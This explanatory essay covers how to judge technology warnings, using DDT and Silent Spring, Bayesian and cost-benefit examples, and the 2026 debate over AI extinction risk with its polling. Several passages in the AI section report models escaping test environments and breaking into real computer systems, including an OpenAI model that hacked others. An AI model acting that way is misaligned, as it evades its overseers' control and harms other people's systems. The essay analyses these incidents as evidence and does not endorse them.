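Mazur counted how many prominent health warnings were about real hazards, while Hansen's group counted how many complaints about needless regulation were justified. Thalidomide belongs in the first study but could hardly appear in the second, because nobody argues that restricting it for pregnant women was a mistake. Mazur rejected 13 of 31 warnings (42 per cent), and Hansen's group accepted 4 of 88 complaints (5 per cent). Averaging these percentages would be meaningless because they measure different things.

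The studies also share at least eleven subjects, and they don't always agree. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, an American official warned that some cranberries contained a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. Resources lists this warning among Mazur's false alarms, but Hansen and Tickner class it as unsettled. Mazur left out the maize blight because it did not threaten human health, while Hansen and Tickner counted it as one of their four false alarms.

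A larger problem is how cases get into a collection. Lawless wrote about alarms that had become major news stories. His book therefore leaves out rumours too feeble to print, which probably raises the share of true warnings. But it also leaves out warnings that a company heeded so quickly that there was no story, and most of these would have been true. The warning about the soya bean containing a Brazil nut protein might easily have gone unreported in this way. Lawless also excluded mining and other workplace hazards. Readers can't tell from the book which of these omissions matters most.

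Other collections openly favour one side. The European Environment Agency wanted to learn from missed warnings, and it says only five of its 34 case studies describe precautionary action. *Health Scares*, a 2023 review, favours the other side because it defines a scare by the gap between perceived and actual danger, which inevitably selects exaggerated fears. Both collections can help explain how people make mistakes, but not how often.

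Medicine offers a better model. California Healthline's *One in Ten Prescription Drugs Either Pulled from Market, Get Label Warning* describes a study that began with 548 approved drugs, whether or not anyone had worried about them. About a tenth had later left the market or received a serious new warning, and the researchers expected the share to reach 20 per cent within 25 years of approval. They could do this because regulators record every drug they approve, whereas nobody keeps a similar register of technology warnings.

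### DDT and *Silent Spring*

Counting how often warnings proved right also means giving each one a single verdict, which is awkward when a warning makes several claims. The most famous example is *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book in which the American biologist Rachel Carson attacked DDT and other pesticides.

DDT protected soldiers from typhus and malaria in the Second World War and later saved millions of lives in poor countries. In the 1950s Americans also sprayed it over fields and neighbourhoods from lorries and aeroplanes, often using far more than the recommended amount (Mazur, 1996, *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*). Carson predicted grave consequences if people went on using insecticides so carelessly, but she did not ask for a complete ban.

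| Carson's warning | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DDT persists and builds up in animals | Scientists found it in wildlife as far away as Antarctica | Right |
| Insects will become resistant | Many did, including mosquitoes that carry malaria | Right |
| Eagles and other birds of prey will fail to breed | Their numbers collapsed in several countries | Right |
| Songbirds will disappear | Many died in sprayed areas, but common species survived | Mostly wrong |
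| Pesticides will cause widespread cancer in people | Nobody has found an epidemic caused by DDT, but some risk is likely | Exaggerated, partly unsettled |

The evidence is strongest for birds of prey. In the late 1960s, after Carson's death, scientists found that a breakdown product of DDT makes these birds lay eggs with thin shells, which break under the parent's weight. Fewer than 500 pairs of bald eagles were nesting in the United States outside Alaska in 1963. By 2007 there were nearly 10,000 pairs, because of the ban on DDT and better protection of the birds and their habitat.

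Carson was wrong about the robin, which she described as "on the verge of extinction". A column in The New York Times (2007) points out that birdwatchers had recorded large numbers of robins before the book appeared. Robins did die in towns that sprayed their elm trees, because they ate earthworms contaminated with DDT. But the species was thriving while Americans were still spraying DDT, so the later ban cannot have saved it. Meiners (2012), in *Silent Spring at 50*, accuses Carson of ignoring evidence that contradicted her, and in this case the charge seems fair.

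Critics have sometimes made Carson's claims about cancer sound cruder than they were. The British writer Matt Ridley discovered that he had used a false quotation, checked the book, and reported on his blog that Carson strongly implied that DDT would cause many deaths from cancer. The passage he quotes is about an outbreak of liver cancer in hatchery trout, which scientists later traced to a mould toxin in the fish's food. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed DDT as probably carcinogenic, though the evidence from people was limited.

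The fiercest accusation against Carson concerns malaria. An article in National Review argues that American restrictions kept DDT from the poor countries that needed it most, while Reno News & Review calls the ban that supposedly killed millions "mythical". The American ban of 1972 exempted public health uses, including malaria control, according to Macmillan's *From Silent Spring To Noisy Summer*, and it did not bind other countries. DDT had also become less useful as mosquitoes developed resistance. Some of the later hostility to Carson had commercial backing, and History News Network's *The History of DDT Shows Government Agencies Have Responsibility for Today's Skepticism* names the tobacco company Philip Morris among those who spread doubt in the 1990s.

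Still, giving up DDT sometimes led to deaths. South Africa stopped spraying it in 1996, and annual malaria cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000, partly because mosquitoes were resistant to the replacement insecticide. The country then went back to DDT, and cases fell sharply.

Both of Mazur's signs counted against *Silent Spring*. Carson had scientific training but was writing as a journalist and citizen, as Resources notes, and the book came soon after the alarms over cranberries and thalidomide. Someone who relied only on these signs would have dismissed Carson's warning about eagles as well as the one about robins.

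### What the source of a warning is worth

The source is still useful evidence if people combine it with a starting estimate. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that half of all warnings are true, and that scientists at recognised institutions issue 60 per cent of the true ones but only 25 per cent of the false ones. Officials and campaigners issue the rest. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a warning from the scientists is true:

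0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.71

For a warning from officials or campaigners, the chance is

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.75) ≈ 0.35

so the scientists are right about twice as often, which is close to what Mazur found.

If only one warning in ten is true, the same calculation gives 21 per cent for the scientists and 6 per cent for the others. The scientists are still much more reliable, but most of their warnings are false. The right starting point therefore depends on how the warnings are selected. Mazur's 58 per cent might be reasonable for a warning that has become a major news story, but it would probably be far too high for someone reading every alarming press release.

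Direct evidence can quickly outweigh the starting estimate. Say that an independent laboratory repeats the scientists' study and gets the same result, which would happen for 80 per cent of true warnings and 10 per cent of false ones. The probability then rises from 21 per cent to

0.21 × 0.8 / (0.21 × 0.8 + 0.79 × 0.1) ≈ 0.68

or 68 per cent. One good repeat of the experiment is worth more here than knowing who gave the warning.

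### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

A low probability doesn't settle what to do. On average, a precaution pays for itself if

probability × loss × effectiveness > cost

where the loss is what the harm would cost if nobody acted, and the effectiveness is the share of that loss the precaution would prevent.

Take the hypothetical pipe lining again, with more invented numbers. A campaign group warns that it damages kidneys, and the water authority puts the chance that this is true at 6 per cent. The illness would cost £500 million. Replacing the lining now would prevent 80 per cent of that and cost £10 million. The expected benefit is

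0.06 × £500 million × 0.8 = £24 million

which is more than twice the cost. Replacement would be worthwhile at any probability above 2.5 per cent, so the authority should act on a warning that is very probably false.

If the authority faced 100 independent warnings like this and acted on them all, it would spend £1 billion and prevent about £2.4 billion of harm. About 94 of the precautions would prove needless, and critics could easily list them, but the six or so harms averted would be much harder to notice. A sensible policy would therefore produce a long list of false alarms, just as a foolish one would.

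The formula is easy to misuse, because anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough loss. The estimate of the loss therefore needs as much evidence as the estimate of the probability. The cost of a precaution also has to include the harm it may do, such as the malaria that followed when South Africa gave up DDT. If replacing the lining disturbed the old pipes and released lead, with an expected cost of £15 million, the total would be £25 million and the authority should leave the lining alone.

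Studying the danger first may also be better than acting at once or doing nothing. Suppose, leaving the lead aside, that a £200,000 study could settle the question within a year, during which 5 per cent of the preventable harm would occur. The authority would then replace the lining only if the danger was real. Its expected gain after costs would be about £22 million, compared with £14 million from replacing the lining immediately. But this works only if the study can detect the harm, and the examination of 252 people that led to leaded petrol going back on sale could not do so.

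## Warnings about artificial intelligence

Some of the people building artificial intelligence (AI) say that it could kill everyone, whereas the makers of leaded petrol and CFCs insisted that their products were safe. Many critics dismiss the warning about AI because it comes from the industry.

### The debate of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers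 who see the hazards carry on because they fear a rival will move faster if they stop.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people want (alignment), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). On 9 September the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, about Hubinger's estimate, and he called it "not unreasonable", the science writer Philip Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

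Insiders had given similar warnings before. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. Jan Leike made a complaint much like Coxon's when he left OpenAI in 2024. His post drew 6.1 million views, whereas Coxon's drew more than 100 million within days.

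Lichtenberg thinks the audience had become readier to think badly of the AI industry, because most Americans had turned against its new data centres. He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the way a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep repeating it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

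Recent events had also made the warning easier to believe. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

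### What the insiders' word is worth

Hubinger's warning is unusually complete, because it specifies the harm, its size, its likelihood and a date. It is still almost impossible to check, because nobody would be left to confirm it if the disaster happened, and a decade without disaster would count only slightly against an estimate of 10 per cent.

In his most quoted sentence, Coxon says that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Hubinger and Marks backed him up, and insiders are good witnesses to what they and their colleagues believe, but that doesn't make them right about what AI will do.

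A single resignation is weak evidence of danger. Suppose that 5,000 people work on advanced AI, and that in any year one in 2,000 of them would resign in public out of a sincere but mistaken fear. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is

1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

so somebody would probably do what Coxon did even if AI were harmless. The agreement of the person in charge of alignment carries more weight, and so do 1,100 signatures. But these people did not form their views independently. Many of them work together, and someone who already fears AI is more likely to take a job making it safe.

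### Does the warning serve the industry?

Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on the public. He says companies present their products as the work of geniuses and their progress as inevitable, and imply that AI is dangerous because it is so brilliant. He quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who regrets "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise paradise and people who predict doom both exaggerate what AI can do.

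Hubinger wrote his post weeks before a planned sale of Anthropic's shares to the public, which could value the company at $2 trillion. Many people took the post for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Critics also suspect that the biggest companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors.

Coxon replied that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares vested. He still has a stake in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives would be unlikely to raise its value. He also said that many executives sound calmer in public than in private, whereas an advertising campaign would need them to sound more alarmed in public.

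Today's AI companies did not invent the warning either, though they may still exploit the fear. Ball mentions *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Ball has a stronger point when he complains that people assume the makers of AI know best. Hubinger may know very well how a model behaves in a laboratory, but whether it could wipe out a species spread across the planet also depends on biology, weapons and politics.

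Critics also complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, gives data centres and AI weapons as examples. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction made readers more worried about a catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments can't show whether politicians, who have time to pass only a few laws, also pay attention to both.

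### Where does the 10 per cent come from?

When a senior researcher gives a figure of 10 per cent, most people assume it is an expert estimate. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has ever seen AI cause an extinction and that no field of research has a record of predicting one. The comparison with nuclear power supports him. Norman Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns to count either, but they could combine the recorded failure rates of pumps and valves. Hubinger had no similar data, and he presented the number as his personal opinion.

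The estimate of 10 per cent should not be treated as a measurement, because there is no good record to base it on. That lack is a poor reason to assume that the true figure is tiny, since someone who puts the chance at one in a million has no better record to draw on. Axios' reporters conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to ignore people who have seen models the public has not.

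### Is this an old mistake?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller places the fear of AI in a long line of exaggerated alarms. Mueller has spent much of his career collecting failed predictions of disaster, especially about nuclear weapons and terrorism. One came from the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow, who wrote in 1960 that if the arms race continued, some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing of a more recent failed prediction by a former OpenAI engineer, who was certain in 2023 that the company was only months away from AI that would improve itself out of control.

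The engineer was wrong about the date, so anyone who gives a date for superintelligence today deserves some extra doubt. Snow's prediction is harder to classify because the alarm may have helped to prevent what he predicted. His prediction applied only if governments failed to limit nuclear weapons, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing them in the atmosphere.

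Like other arguments from past false alarms, Mueller's depends on how he chose his cases and on whether AI resembles them. AI differs from a bomb in at least one important way, because a bomb stays where people put it. People who warn about AI fear it because it can act, as the models that left their test environments did. Those incidents show that developers can temporarily lose control of a model, but not that a model could kill everyone.

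### Would rushed rules do more harm?

The American writer Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, is more concerned about the response than the risk. He argues that AI is a tool with different uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and defence, rather than a single thing to regulate, and that existing laws can deal with these uses if legislators adapt them. He notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, seem to agree despite their differences. Trump promised on 19 September to catch wrongdoers through the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System", and Khan wrote that AI companies have no exemption from current law.

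Lind overstates the agreement. Khan wanted officials to enforce existing laws alongside "any new efforts", and did not say that existing laws were enough. Those laws also have a weakness, since courts mostly act after the damage is done, which would be too late to prevent extinction. For this reason the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen wants to slow AI down until there are compulsory safeguards and thorough testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

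Dividing AI by its uses also fits badly with the summer's incidents, because a general-purpose model that breaks into other people's computers does not fall under a single use such as medicine or commerce. Lind may be right that hasty rules tend to be bad, but that concerns the remedy and gives no reason to dismiss the danger as a panic.

### Which complaints recur on left and right?

People on both the left and the right accuse those who warn about AI of self-interest. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said that Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He feared that the warnings would lead to too much regulation. Lennard, writing for the left-leaning Intercept, also suspects the executives' motives, but fears that the warnings let companies escape scrutiny for what they are doing now.

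Appeals to existing law also come from both sides. Trump uses them to promise the industry freedom, and Khan to threaten its chief executives with prosecution. Objections to the 10 per cent figure have no obvious political leaning.

Politicians who believe the warning come from both parties too. Within about two days of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Trump dismisses the idea that AI could end humanity, so Republican voters have heard no consistent message about the danger from their party's leading politicians.

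### How worried are Americans?

The answer depends heavily on the question:

- In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).
- Politico's poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September found that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. They included 17 per cent who called it "almost certain", according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).
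- Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and they want to slow development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September.
- Some 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.
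- In October, 64 per cent of Americans told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could, without contradiction, call it unlikely, a moderate risk and a cause for concern. The rise from 27 per cent in June to 63 and 73 per cent in September therefore does not show that Coxon changed many minds. The June poll found that 25 per cent of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues, which suggests that many people who hold this belief do not hold it firmly.

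### Do the parties disagree about the danger?

Several polls compare the views of Democrats and Republicans. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups gave almost identical answers when researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky they thought AI would be for society. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* describes a survey in which 2,177 adults were asked, between 18 February and 1 March 2026, whether "a technology", not specifically AI, would end the human race.

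Other questions concerned what to do about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports the views of 1,330 adults, surveyed between 17 February and 20 March, on government regulation. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, asked about their priorities and about the president. The Politico figures in the table compare people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with those who voted for Donald Trump.

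| View | Poll | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very risky for society (top two of five answers) | Eom and colleagues | 49% | 47% | 2 points |
| Safety should come before innovation in AI | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov | 46% | 37% | 9 points |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, in The Express Tribune | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
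| AI development should pause | Politico, in The Express Tribune | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI* | 86% | 18% | 68 points |

Voters in the two parties differ only a little about the danger of AI, more about the remedy, and a great deal about Trump. The gap over the danger is probably real. If Politico's poll included about 750 voters for each candidate, the true gap would be roughly 5 to 15 points after allowing for sampling error. That is much smaller than the gap of nearly 50 points over the cause of global warming in 2016, and a majority of Trump voters share the concern about AI.

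The wide partisan gap over Trump's handling of AI reflects views of Trump more than views of AI. In the same poll, 95 per cent of Democrats and 23 per cent of Republicans disapproved of his performance as president, a gap of 72 points. Republicans were also less sure of him on AI. While 77 per cent approved of his performance overall, only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy, and 42 per cent were not sure.

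Many voters have not decided which party to trust on AI. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 42 per cent of registered voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 29 per cent the Republicans. The other 29 per cent saw no difference or had no opinion, while on immigration that share was 9 per cent.

This may not last, because the parties have begun to differ about whether they like AI. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figure was 44 per cent for Democrats and 56 per cent for Republicans, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026) likewise reported an April poll in which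 53 per cent of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61 per cent of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. Trump has promoted the industry since he returned to office in January 2025, so voters may be following his cue, and if so, they could also divide by party over AI's dangers.

### When the makers give the warning

The makers of a technology rarely warn that it could be disastrous, although the scientists who met at Asilomar did so about genetic engineering. People who distrust industry can reasonably conclude from such a warning either that the company is exaggerating to sell its product or that nobody should trust it with anything so dangerous.

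Most Americans do distrust the makers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none at all. In the same poll, 73 per cent were concerned about human survival. Even if these two groups overlapped as little as possible,

74 + 73 − 100 = 47 per cent

of Americans belonged to both. At least 47 of every 74 people who distrusted AI's leaders, or nearly two-thirds, were therefore worried about the danger anyway. Politico's poll asked more directly about motives. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant what they said, and 26 per cent thought that they were marketing their products.

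However, people who fear AI may not have learned that fear from its makers. In the weeks before Coxon resigned, the research firm Engagious used focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women to test whether the makers' warnings persuade anyone. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in which participants reacted to a script in favour of AI safety rules.

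The July script cited warnings of a catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who all run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to both groups.

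Engagious was looking for arguments that work, not measuring opinion, and focus groups are too small to represent the country. The August script also differed in other ways, including an open admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the break-in may not fully explain the result. The result still makes sense, because outsiders can investigate a break-in but have to take an executive's warning on trust.

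Participants supported the proposed rules, such as government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea. Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side of the debate, but participants doubted its claims that AI would transform health, food production and the economy. They seem to have been about as sceptical of the industry's promises as conservatives were of its warnings.

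### Sceptics who changed their minds

Some prominent researchers once thought dangerous AI was too remote to worry about. Hinton believed AI with general abilities like a person's was decades away, until he shortened his estimate in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, with Hinton, also shortened his estimate. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that he used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades.

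Cruz's alarm is also notable because in 2025 he had championed a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI. It is less clear that he changed his mind, since he could find the risk frightening and still oppose most rules against it.

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds after seeing what new systems could do, as the conservatives in the focus groups did after hearing about the break-in. That is a better reason to change one's mind than the popularity of a post on X. But the news covers famous researchers who become worried, and nobody has counted those who have quietly become less worried.
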